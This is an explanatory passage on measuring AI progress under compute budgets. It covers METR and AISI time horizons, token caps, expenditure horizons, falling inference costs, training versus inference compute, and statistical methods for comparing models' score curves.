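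A comparison of two models can be less uncertain than the estimate for either one, because some assumptions cancel out. If both models run on the same rented chips, the hourly price doesn't affect the ratio of their costs. Active parameters, batch sizes and margins can differ between the models, so uncertainty about them still affects the comparison.

Suppose A scored 60% and B scored 55% in the earlier example. If each model's size is uncertain by a factor of two, B used between 0.3 and 4.8 times as much arithmetic as A. If B used more, A would lead by at least five points at any amount of arithmetic between the two, provided extra compute doesn't lower either score. If B used less, A's lead could be smaller, or B could be ahead. The conversion therefore doesn't show which model is better at equal arithmetic. If B had used 40 million tokens instead of 4 million, the ratio would be between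 3 and 48, and A would lead at any ratio in that range.

Anyone who converts one measure of compute into another should state the lowest and highest plausible values of each conversion factor, carry both through the calculation, and claim a ranking only if it holds across the whole resulting range.

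## Comparing model generations and measuring progress

To measure progress, testers compare models released months or years apart. Even when every model gets the same compute budget, the size of that budget affects how fast progress appears to be, because newer models usually gain more from extra compute than older ones.

### The time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a stated success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long a human expert takes on each task, then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to each model's results. With *t* as the human time, such a curve can be written as

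P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

A model's 50% time horizon, *h*, is the number of hours a human needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The exponent *β* sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × 0.25^(1/*β*), so a model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours has an 80% horizon of 2 hours if *β* is 1, but only 30 minutes if *β* is 0.5.

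METR (2026) stressed in a January post on the measure's limitations that a model's horizon refers to an amount of human labour, and that the model may take much more or much less time than the human. A 14-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can work alone for 14 hours.

The definition also doesn't specify how much the model may spend. METR considers this a minor problem if a model stops improving at a cost far below the human's, but a serious problem if it is still improving when its costs approach human wages.

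### AISI's cyber horizons under two caps

AISI estimated 80% horizons on its hacking exercises with caps of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per task. AISI published these results in July 2026:

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Current frontier | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |
| One recent frontier model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |

The higher cap also made the trend about 60% steeper for models released over the past year. AISI had previously estimated, using the lower cap, that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that rate also held over the past year, a trend 60% steeper would mean horizons doubled every 2.9 months, growing 17-fold in a year instead of 6-fold.

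This difference would greatly change a forecast of when models will complete hacking tasks that take a human a 40-hour week. If the length of task they can complete starts at 2 hours and doubles every 4.7 months, it would reach 40 hours in about 20 months. If it starts at 14 hours and doubles every 2.9 months, it would take four or five months.

Neither forecast deserves much confidence, because the trends are based on about a year of frontier models and AISI's post gives no margin of error for the 60%. AISI also took the lower-cap results from longer runs, so the 2-hour horizon may understate what a model could do if it were told its budget was small. The 14-hour horizon may also be too short, because some tasks need more than 50 million tokens. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs, one recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would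 have taken an engineer weeks.

### Why a cap hides progress on long tasks

Longer tasks usually take more tokens, so a token cap cuts them off first. Suppose every task takes one million tokens per hour of human work. Suppose also that, with enough tokens, last year's best model can complete tasks that take a human up to 2 hours, and this year's can complete tasks that take a human up to 16 hours.

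| Cap | Last year's model | This year's model | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 1 hour | 1 hour | None |
| 4 million tokens | 2 hours | 4 hours | 2-fold |
| 16 million tokens or more | 2 hours | 16 hours | 8-fold |

The older model stops improving once the cap reaches 2 million tokens, while the newer one continues to improve up to 16 million. A tester who kept the cap at 1 million would conclude that progress had stopped.

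AISI checked the link between task length and tokens on 78 of its hacking exercises and 211 of METR's software tasks. For each task, it compared the human time with the fewest tokens that any model had needed to solve it. The two are related by a power law,

tokens needed = *k* × *t*^*α*

with an exponent *α* of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. Doubling the length of a task therefore multiplies the tokens needed by between 1.6 and 2.

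The exponent is uncertain. Tasks vary widely around the trend, which AISI has tested only on hacking and software. Tasks that no model solved have no minimum token count, and a token cap excludes any solution that would have exceeded it. Both make long tasks appear to need fewer tokens than they do, which lowers the estimated exponent. But models solve easy tasks more often, which gives those tasks more chances of an unusually short solution and raises the estimate.

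AISI's own examples don't fit this range well. It says a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. An hour-long task is 60 times as long as a one-minute task, so it should take 18 to 60 times as many tokens, but in these examples it takes about 1,000 times as many. The examples are therefore rough orders of magnitude at best.

The cap also can't be the only limit on the horizon. If it were, a budget 20 times as large would allow tasks 20 times as long with an exponent of 1, or 72 times as long with an exponent of 0.7, but AISI's frontier horizon grew only 7-fold. Models evidently fail many longer tasks for other reasons, or need far more tokens to solve them reliably than the fewest used in a successful attempt.

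### Reach, reliability and efficiency

AISI divides the gains between generations into three kinds. Newer models solve tasks that older ones never solved (reach), succeed more often on tasks that both can solve (reliability), and solve some tasks with fewer tokens (efficiency).

A hypothetical benchmark of ten tasks shows how reach and reliability combine. The old model can solve five tasks, each in 60% of its attempts, for a score of 30%. The new model can solve seven, each in 80% of its attempts, for a score of 56%. If the new model had improved only in reach, it would have scored 42%, so reach accounts for 12 points of the gain and reliability for the other 14. If the reliability gain is counted first, reliability accounts for 10 points and reach for 16. Which of the two contributed more can therefore depend on the order of the calculation.

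Greater efficiency makes the score curve rise earlier. If the new model solved the same tasks just as reliably with half the tokens, it would score higher under a tight cap and the same under a generous one. Gains in reach tend to show up mainly under generous caps, because the hardest tasks usually need the most tokens. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing generations over a wide range of shared budgets.

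The averages also don't show that newer models do worse than their predecessors on some tasks. AISI reports such losses on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. Some of these losses may be due to chance. If an old model solves a task 70% of the time and a new one 80% of the time, the new model will still succeed less often in about 23% of comparisons with five attempts each. Chance should cause a smaller share of reversals across a whole benchmark, because they can't happen on tasks that both models always solve or always fail. AISI hasn't yet published the detailed analysis needed to separate chance from real losses.

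### Larger tasks and higher relative spending

If newer models need more compute to show their gains, progress might depend on spending that can't keep growing. The philosopher Toby Ord asks whether costs are rising faster than time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete. If both triple each year, the cost of using a model relative to a human stays the same, but if costs grow faster, models become less competitive with human labour even as their horizons lengthen.

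In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt separates two reasons for rising inference costs. A model may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a human did them, or it may cost more relative to a human doing the same task. Greenblatt uses "inference scaling" only for the second.

Let *C* be the model's cost, *w* the human's hourly wage and *t* the human's working time. The model's relative cost is

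*f* = *C* / (*w* × *t*)

If wages stay the same, growth in *C* equals growth in *t* times growth in *f*. Suppose an old model does one-hour tasks for $10 each, while a human charges $100 an hour, so the model's relative cost is 10%.

| New model | Growth in cost | Growth in task length | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-hour tasks for $80 | 8-fold | 8-fold | 10% |
| 8-hour tasks for $400 | 40-fold | 8-fold | 50% |

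The next generation could repeat the first kind of gain without becoming less competitive. The second kind can't continue for long, because one more doubling of relative cost would make the model as expensive as the human.

Greenblatt expects a model's cost to rise roughly in proportion to task length at first, and then much faster as tasks approach the limit of the model's ability. With a better model, cost stays roughly proportional to length for longer tasks. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The charts in the post use invented data, so they illustrate the hypothesis but aren't evidence for it.

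AISI's results provide some evidence for the proportional range, at least for the cheapest successes. With an exponent of 0.7, a task ten times as long needs five times as many tokens, so its relative cost halves if the price per token stays the same. With an exponent of 1, the relative cost doesn't change.

AISI's horizons suggest that higher relative spending also contributes. Raising the token budget 20-fold lengthened the frontier horizon 7-fold, so the budget almost tripled relative to the length of the tasks. But the model was still far cheaper than a human. At $150 an hour, 14 hours of human work costs $2,100. A run of 50 million tokens cost about $10 in AISI's earlier tests, or about half a percent as much. The gap may be unusually large here because hacking exercises with a clear test of success may favour models.

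### METR's expenditure horizon

To find that point directly, a tester has to measure human and model performance on the same cost scale. In July, METR (2026) proposed doing this with the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a human and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more improvement than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible. Since May 2024, 82 records have cut the training time on the same hardware from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

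METR estimated the cost of human progress in two ways. Two leading contributors said they had spent about 24 hours on each of six records, which together gave a 9.8% improvement, or around 14 hours per percentage point. A language model also estimated the hours behind each record from its code and discussion, and METR scaled these estimates up because they were lower than the contributors' own. The combined evidence suggested about 16 hours per 1% improvement. At a wage of $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. If *A*(*x*) is the percentage improvement that an agent achieves with *x* dollars, the expenditure horizon *X* satisfies

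*A*(*X*) = *X* / 2,500

METR let six models work on record 78 for up to five days and $10,000 each, including the cost of chips for their experiments. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR reran their solutions. The other four models had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. The table shows how the two best results depend on the assumed cost of human progress.

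| Human cost per 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If human progress costs ten times as much, Opus 4.8's horizon becomes 120 times as long. The leading model also changes, although the difference at $1,000 is small. The $14,400 figure exceeds the run's maximum budget, so it requires an assumption about how the agent would have spent more money.

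The estimate of human time could easily be too low. One contributor reported about 500 hours of general thinking and discussion, on top of the time spent working on 18 specific records. Spread evenly, that time would add 28 hours to each record, more than doubling the 24 hours in METR's interviews. The estimate also excludes work by outside researchers whose papers inspired some of the records.

The agent and human figures also cover different costs. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of most agents' spending, while the human figure covers only labour. This omission is small for the two contributors, because each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records. The agents probably ran more experiments than they needed, since METR gave them continuous access to 32 chips. METR expects that a more efficient setup would reduce the agents' costs without greatly changing their horizons.

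Equal improvements in training time aren't always equally useful. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and would have rejected the others as too closely fitted to the test. METR's horizons include the full speedup. They also don't cover people working with AI, which is how many researchers would use these models. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test didn't include the newer Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5.

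The best amount to spend on an agent can be less than its expenditure horizon. Suppose an agent finds a 1% improvement for $500 and then makes no further progress. If a human would charge $2,500 for the same improvement, the agent's expenditure horizon is $2,500, but the buyer should stop at $500 and hire a human for further work. METR calls the $2,000 difference the cost saving and considers it closer to the agent's economic value, though harder to estimate.

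The expenditure horizon works as a measure only while agents' returns diminish faster than humans' do. If an agent stayed more cost-effective than humans at every budget, its curve would never cross theirs and its horizon would be undefined.

### The falling cost of a fixed score

Another way to measure progress is to fix a score and track the lowest cost of reaching it. An Epoch AI study, summarised in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), did this for five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. It found that the cost fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) reports this rate for the period since 2023, and coarser evidence suggests it goes back to late 2021.

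How quickly the cost of reaching a given score falls depends on how recently models first reached it. Costs fell 75-fold per year at first, but only 4.7-fold per year two years later. In one example, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents per question in early 2025, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna could match it for 0.04 cents. That 725-fold drop, or about 80-fold per year, is far from typical of the overall trend.

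Other methods give very different rates. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the price per token at a given level of performance fell 9- to 900-fold per year, but this measure doesn't account for any increase in the number of tokens used. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tracked the cheapest model to reach each of several levels on Artificial Analysis's index. The median decline was 73-fold per year, while an average weighted by statistical precision was 32,000-fold. The weighted average fell to 27-fold when one level was left out because the expensive o1 had distorted its trend.

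Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that quality-adjusted prices across the whole market fell much more slowly, by 0.73 log points (about 2.1-fold) per year. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. When Zhu recalculated the index without benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the models' ranking barely changed (correlation 0.998), but the yearly price trend moved by 0.49 log points, a factor of 1.6. A set of benchmarks can therefore be reliable enough to rank models but not to measure how fast they are improving.

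### Technical progress and competition

A lower price may reflect more efficient models, cheaper chips or thinner profit margins. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model had used on a benchmark by the lowest available price at each date, then fitted

log(price) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × logit(score) + *β*₂ × time

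The logit of a score *s* is ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The coefficient *β*₂ measures how fast the price changes at a fixed score. The regression includes only models that were on the Pareto frontier of price and score when they appeared.

Many companies can host an open-weight model, so Gundlach and colleagues assumed that competition keeps its price close to the cost of computation. They treated the decline in open-weight prices as technical progress and divided out a 30% yearly fall in hardware costs. The remainder is algorithmic progress, a broad category that includes better training data and more efficient model designs. The table applies this approach to their estimates, and its last column is the rate for all models divided by the rate for open-weight models.

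| Benchmark | Total yearly decline | Algorithms | Hardware | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| AIME | 11.7-fold | 3.3 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

The factors in each row multiply to give the total. On both benchmarks, algorithms contributed about a threefold yearly decline, while the contribution of competition varied widely. The uncertainty is large, with a 90% interval for algorithmic progress of 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond and 1.4 to 7.9 on AIME. If hosts of open-weight models also cut their margins, some of the apparent technical progress is due to competition.

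The threefold figure also describes only the best-value models. Among all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 1.2-fold per year, less than falling hardware costs alone would produce. Developers may have designed many of these models for speed or other tasks, so the slower decline doesn't mean algorithms stopped improving. But a buyer who doesn't switch to the cheapest suitable model shouldn't expect a threefold yearly gain from algorithms.

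### Why spending at the frontier still rises

The cost of reaching a fixed score fell, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold per year. Each trend is based on only five to seven record-setting results, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Both trends can hold because the top score keeps rising. Suppose last year's best model cost $100 to run on a benchmark, and a new model can now match its score for $10. If this year's best model costs $300 to run, the cost of reaching last year's top score has fallen tenfold, while the cost of reaching the current top score has tripled. At today's prices, this year's top score costs 30 times as much as last year's.

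In Greenblatt's terms, this is a rise in relative spending, because a human would still charge the same to answer the same questions. It doesn't show that progress on longer tasks requires rising relative spending, or that models are close to human cost on these benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that high initial costs matter less if they fall quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million to reach that score, at about a third of the total cost, even though each token cost almost three times as much. If costs keep falling tenfold per year, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it will cost $500 two years later.

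Benchmarks may exaggerate how quickly the cost of doing equally good work in practice is falling. Developers often train small, cheap models on the output of larger ones. Epoch AI notes that these models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere.

Controlling for cost also lowers estimates of progress. On GPQA Diamond, scores on the Pareto frontier rose by 1.30 logits per year, but by only 0.68 once Gundlach and colleagues controlled for cost. From a starting score of 50%, those rates would give about 79% and 66% after a year. Roughly half of the measured progress was therefore associated with higher spending. On AIME, controlling for cost reduced the rate only from 2.6 to 2.2 logits per year. These are statistical adjustments across different models, and they can't replace testing each generation at the same budgets.

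### Training compute and the top scores

Progress also comes from training models with more compute. As a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Ruiloba Portilla examined whether inference compute could replace training compute. MIRI's governance team has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The ban would be less effective if a smaller model could match a larger one just by using more tokens.

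The analysis combines test results from Artificial Analysis with estimates of training compute from Epoch AI. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the results by training compute and number of inference tokens, then averaged the ten highest scores in each group. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token level. Models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, while those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. The difference is a factor of 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. The post gives it as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25.

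Averaging the top ten favours groups with more results. Suppose two groups of models are equally good, with scores that follow a bell curve around 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The ten best of 20 results would average about 58%, and the ten best of 100 would average about 67%, so the larger group would lead by nine points. This bias could exaggerate or hide the effect of training compute, depending on which group has more results.

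The selection also means that each line on the chart connects different models, so a flat line doesn't show that any particular model has stopped improving. The highest-scoring models may also be newer, with better training data and methods, which may explain some of the improvement that appears to come from training compute.

Top scores still matter for MIRI's question, because a training limit has to hold for the best models below it, not for average ones. Selecting each group's top ten from random samples of equal size would reduce the bias.

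Equal token counts also favour larger models, since they usually do more arithmetic per token. If the number of active parameters grows with the square root of training compute, a model with ten times the training compute does 3.2 times as much arithmetic per token. The smaller model, using 14 times as many tokens, would then do only about 4.5 times as much arithmetic as the larger one.

A comparison of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b avoids some of these problems. OpenAI released them on the same day, and Epoch AI estimates that training the larger model took nine times as much compute. It does only about 40% more arithmetic per token, because it has 5.1 billion active parameters and the smaller one has 3.6 billion. The larger model scored higher across the range of token counts tested. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, its score also rose about five times as fast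 with extra tokens, although each model's rate comes from only two effort settings. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more from extra tokens.

This is better evidence that training compute matters at equal token counts, but it comes from a single pair of models that also differ in size. Neither analysis covers repeated attempts, which could still greatly help a model trained below MIRI's limit on tasks where a program can check the answers.

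## Comparing whole score curves

When two models are compared at a single shared budget, which one scores higher can depend on the budget chosen. Testing both over a range of budgets avoids this problem, but the reader still has to draw a conclusion from two curves. The scores below are for two new hypothetical models, A and B, both priced at $1 per million tokens.

| Model | 1 million tokens | 2 million | 4 million | 8 million | 16 million | 32 million |
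|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 38% | 46% | 54% | 60% | 62% |
| B | 20% | 27% | 35% | 43% | 51% | 59% |

### Five ways to summarise a curve

In its July 2026 note, METR lists five metrics for comparing models with each other, separate from those for comparing models with people. METR doesn't recommend any of the five for general use, because each suits a different question and shape of curve.

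| Metric | Formula | Question it answers | Curve shape that makes it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | *s*(*x*₀) | Which model does better with this budget? | Still rising at *x*₀, so the result depends on the budget chosen |
| Score at a practical plateau | *s*(*x*) at the point where the slope falls below a threshold | How well can the model do when more spending barely helps? | Never levels off |
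| Spending for a fixed score | *s*⁻¹(*s*₀), the least *x* with *s*(*x*) ≥ *s*₀ | What does this level of performance cost? | Never reaches *s*₀ |
| Returns to spending | Change in *s*, or in log *s*, per unit of log *x* | How much does more spending help? | Slope changes along the curve |
| Score net of cost | The *ŝ* that solves *U*(*ŝ*, 0) = max over *x* of *U*(*s*(*x*), *x*) | What is the model worth at its best budget? | Still worth paying for at the largest budget tested |

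Model A leads by 11 points at a fixed budget of 4 million tokens and by 3 points at 32 million. METR considers the score at one reasonable budget sufficient if the curves flatten early, but these curves don't.

Whether A has reached a plateau depends on the threshold. Its last doubling added 2 points, a rate of 6.6 points per tenfold increase in budget. A tester who calls any rate below 10 points a plateau would give A a plateau score of 62%, but under AISI's threshold of one point, A is still improving. B has no plateau under either rule. Models can also plateau for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both levelled off within 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

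If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the token budget between the tested budgets, A needs about 5.7 million tokens to score 50%, and B needs about 14.7 million. A needs about 23 million to score 61%. B never reaches 61% in the test, so the number of tokens it would need is unknown.

The return from using more tokens can be measured in points gained or as an elasticity, the change in log *s* divided by the change in log *x*, and the two measures can give different results. Between 4 and 8 million tokens, both models gain 8 points, but the elasticity is 0.23 for A and 0.30 for B. B's elasticity is higher only because its score starts lower. Neither measure shows which model is better, so a report of returns should also include the scores.

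Real curves can be fairly shallow. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1 on its Intelligence Index at all five effort settings. Output rose from 13.1 million to 143.7 million tokens and the score rose from 58 to 66, or about 7.7 points per tenfold increase in output. The last step, from extra-high to maximum effort, added one point and raised the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76.

Calculating the score net of cost requires a utility function *U*, which gives the monetary value of a higher score. Suppose a solved task is worth $100. Each percentage point is then worth $1 per task, and a million tokens also cost $1, so the net score is *s* − *x*, with *x* in millions of tokens. A's net score is highest at 8 million tokens, where it is 54 − 8 = 46, so a buyer would be equally happy with a free model that solved 46% of tasks. B's highest net score is 35, at either 8 or 16 million tokens.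 If a solved task is worth $1,000, the highest net scores rise to 58.8 for A and 55.8 for B, both at 32 million tokens. That is the largest budget tested, so either model's net score might be higher at a larger budget.

All five metrics rely on the assumption that the benchmark score is a fair summary of many tasks. METR thinks this assumption is probably safe if every task is equally valuable or if the same tasks are hard for all models. Otherwise, two models with identical curves could be useful for quite different work.

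### When one efficiency ratio is enough

It would be convenient to reduce the two curves to a statement such as "B needs 2.6 times as many tokens as A". Call this ratio *k*:

*k* = *s_B*⁻¹(*s*₀) / *s_A*⁻¹(*s*₀)

The ratio describes the two models fully only if it is the same for every target score *s*₀. In that case, whatever score A reaches with *x* tokens, B reaches with *k* × *x*:

*s_A*(*x*) = *s_B*(*k* × *x*)

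Since log(*k* × *x*) = log *k* + log *x*, B's curve on a logarithmic axis is A's curve moved right by log *k*. Conversely, if one curve is the other moved sideways, the horizontal distance between them is the same at every height.

The invented models meet this condition over part of the range. B needs about 2.6 times as many tokens as A to score 30%, 38%, 46% or 54%. The condition fails at higher scores, where A's curve flattens and B's doesn't. If B kept gaining 8 points per doubling, it would reach 62% at about 41 million tokens, only 1.3 times as many as A needs, and would then overtake A. Someone who measured the ratio at 50% and applied it to harder work would choose the wrong model.

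Successive generations of real models don't usually differ by a sideways shift. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved far more FrontierMath problems than older ones but didn't use clearly fewer tokens on the problems they could solve. On the hacking exercises, newer models did use fewer tokens, but the reduction was larger on harder tasks, so no single ratio would be right there either. For a score that the older model can't reach at any budget, *k* is infinite. Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research post on inference scaling, expects better models to move the cost curve slightly left and also extend it to longer tasks.

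### A ranking test for uncertain conversions

The horizontal distance between two curves also shows how large a conversion error a ranking can survive. Let *c_A* and *c_B* be the true compute per unit of the proxy, such as operations per token. When A uses *x* tokens, it performs *c_A* × *x* operations. With the same number of operations, B could use

(*c_A* / *c_B*) × *x* tokens.

If B's compute per token may be up to *r* times lower than A's, B could have as many as *r* × *x* tokens. A's lead at equal compute is therefore safe only if

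*s_A*(*x*) ≥ *s_B*(*r* × *x*) at every budget *x* in the range tested.

This assumes that B never scores lower when it uses more compute. If it can, A has to match B's highest score across all the compute budgets that the uncertainty allows.

| A's budget | A's score | B with the same tokens | B with twice the tokens (*r* = 2) | B with four times the tokens (*r* = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30% | 20% | 27% | 35% |
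| 2 million | 38% | 27% | 35% | 43% |
| 4 million | 46% | 35% | 43% | 51% |
| 8 million | 54% | 43% | 51% | 59% |
| 16 million | 60% | 51% | 59% | not run |
| 32 million | 62% | 59% | not run | not run |

At equal tokens, A leads in every row. With *r* = 2, it still leads from 1 to 16 million tokens, but only by 1 to 3 points. With *r* = 4, it trails in every row that has a score for B.

Suppose the best estimates give the two models equal numbers of active parameters. If only B's number is uncertain, by a factor of two, then *r* is 2 and the ranking holds up to 16 million tokens. If both numbers are uncertain by a factor of two, *r* is 4 and the test fails. A failure means that the data fit either order, not that B is the better model.

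To check whether A's lead in the 32-million row holds when B gets twice as many tokens, the tester has to run B with 64 million tokens, twice A's largest budget. If B scored 67%, as its trend suggests, the lead would not hold. A tester who expects to need this check should therefore give the trailing model the larger budget.

A report can also state the largest *r* at which the ranking still holds. This equals the smallest horizontal gap between the curves, expressed as a ratio. Up to 8 million tokens, it is about 2.6 for A and B. Readers can then judge whether their uncertainty about model size, prices or chips is large enough to change the ranking.

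### Error bars for curves

A lead of one to three points means little without its margin of error. If both models attempt the same tasks, the tester can reduce that margin by comparing them task by task. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) starts from a decomposition by Miller, in which a score on question *i* is

*sᵢ* = *xᵢ* + *εᵢ*

Here *xᵢ* is the model's expected score on that question and *εᵢ* is random variation between answers. Two models tend to find the same questions hard, and taking the difference on each question removes much of that shared difficulty. With *dᵢ* as A's average score on task *i* minus B's, and *d̄* as the mean difference over *n* tasks, the standard error of the lead is

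SE = √[Σ(*dᵢ* − *d̄*)² / (*n* × (*n* − 1))]

Suppose two models each attempt 400 tasks once. Both solve 200, only the first solves 40, only the second solves 20, and neither solves the other 140, so the scores are 60% and 55%. If the tester treats the scores as coming from two separate samples, the 5-point lead has a 95% margin of error of 6.8 points and could be due to chance. A paired calculation, which compares the models task by task, reduces the margin to 3.8 points, making the lead clear. Without pairing, the tester would have needed more than three times as many tasks to get that precision.

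#### Repeated runs are not new tasks

Repeated runs can make results look more precise than they are. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks five times each, always solving half of them and always failing the rest. Treating the 500 results as independent gives a standard error of 2.2 points. But the repeats added no information about how the model would do on other tasks, so the correct standard error is 5 points, based on 100 tasks.

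The general correction adds a term for every pair of runs on the same task. With *N* runs in total,

SE² = SE²(naive) + (1/*N*²) × Σ (*s* − *s̄*)(*s*′ − *s̄*)

where *s* and *s*′ are the scores of two different runs on one task, *s̄* is the overall average, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. In the example, the naive part is 0.0005 and the added part is 0.002, which gives the 5 points. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, handles the problem by resampling whole tasks, as Moon did with the AIME problems.

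This mistake may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software gives standard errors 40 to 60% too small. A published margin of ±4 points would then be between ±7 and ±10 when corrected. However, if a claim concerns only the tasks in the test, only variation between runs counts as noise. The model in the example gets the same result on a task every time, so its score on those 100 tasks has a standard error of zero.

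#### Where two curves cross

Uncertainty in the gap between two score curves becomes a much larger uncertainty in the budget at which they cross. If the gap changes by *m* points per tenfold increase in budget near the crossing, and has a standard error of SE points, then the log₁₀ of the crossing budget has a standard error of about SE / *m*.

In the earlier leaderboard example, one model trailed by 2 points at 10 million tokens and led by 1 at 100 million, so the curves crossed at about 46 million and *m* was 3. With a standard error of 2 points, the 95% interval extends 1.96 × 2/3 ≈ 1.3 powers of ten, or a factor of 20, in each direction. The crossing could be anywhere from about 2 million to 900 million tokens, so we can't be confident that the curves cross within the tested range.

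Resampling gives a better interval when the curves aren't straight. The tester draws tasks at random with replacement, keeping each task's runs at all budgets together, then redraws both curves and records where they cross. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the crossings form the interval. Some redrawn curves may never cross, and the tester should report how often that happens.

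Testing at many budgets also makes it more likely that some difference will appear significant by chance. Someone who compares two models at ten budgets and reports only the one where the difference is significant needs a correction such as Holm's, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. *evalci* applies such corrections to every comparison made, including any the user would prefer to omit. A claim that one model leads at all ten budgets needs no correction, because its lead must be significant at every budget.

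### Beyond the largest budget

A straight line on a logarithmic chart may not stay straight beyond the measured range. B gains 8 points with each doubling of tokens, so if the trend continued, it would score 67% at 64 million tokens and 75% at 128 million. The line would pass 100% at about 1.1 billion tokens, so it must bend before then, but the data don't show where.

The logarithmic axis also hides the cost. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* makes this point about OpenAI's charts for o1, where steady gains required exponentially more compute. B's first doubling, from 2 to 4 million tokens, adds 8 points for an extra $2 per task. Gaining another 8 points from the first doubling beyond the tested range would cost an extra $32 per task.

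Evidence on forecasting score curves is mixed. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted a formula that accurately extrapolated one published curve of error rate against reasoning length on a competition mathematics exam. This is encouraging, but the curve was smooth and the problems were short. Agents that work for hours seem harder to predict. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models and statistical methods could forecast the rest of a curve from its beginning. On smooth curves of training loss, the best language model scored 0.66 on a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than repeating the last value. For a single run by a research agent, forecasts were no better than repeating the last value. When the forecaster read all the runs on a task together, it could still rank tasks by how much improvement was left, with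 a rank correlation of 0.72.

An extrapolation can also fail because the test protocol no longer matches how the model is used. METR quotes a result from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), in which the share of problems with at least one correct answer often rose steadily over a ten-thousand-fold increase in samples. Where no automatic check was available, choosing answers by voting or with a learned scoring function stopped yielding better results after several hundred samples. Extending the first curve to predict performance without an automatic check would greatly overestimate it.

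AISI lists predicting high-budget scores from lower-budget runs as an open question and is developing methods to do it. Until those methods have proven reliable, a dashed line extending a score curve beyond the last tested budget is a guess, and any ranking that depends on it needs to be checked with a new run at the higher budget.

### Publishing curves in practice

In the abstract of a talk at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Brown proposes that evaluators plot performance against compute, and that benchmarks and developers' safety frameworks take realistic high-compute use into account. McFadyen and colleagues make more detailed recommendations:

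- Evaluators should report scores over a range of budgets, and say whether gains come from new tasks, better reliability or lower token use.
- They should document the rules on retries, feedback and parallel runs, and justify them by the use that the test is meant to represent.
- For trends, they should compare generations under one protocol, at matched budgets within a wide shared range.

Hariri and colleagues add that a budget needs a declared unit, and that resources which can't be added together, such as tokens and calls to an answer checker, belong on separate axes.

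Measuring a score curve costs more than measuring a single score, mainly because of the runs at the largest budget. At AISI's earlier cost of about $10 for a run of 50 million tokens, five runs on each of 100 tasks cost $5,000 per model. A limit of a billion tokens would raise that to $100,000 if every run used its full budget. Scores at smaller budgets add almost no cost if the tester reads them off the long runs. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* uses a cheaper design, which caps total output at set multiples of one attempt's output and counts every call toward the cap, including calls that criticise or choose among answers. This design can show whether four times the output helps a model, but it doesn't hold compute equal between models.

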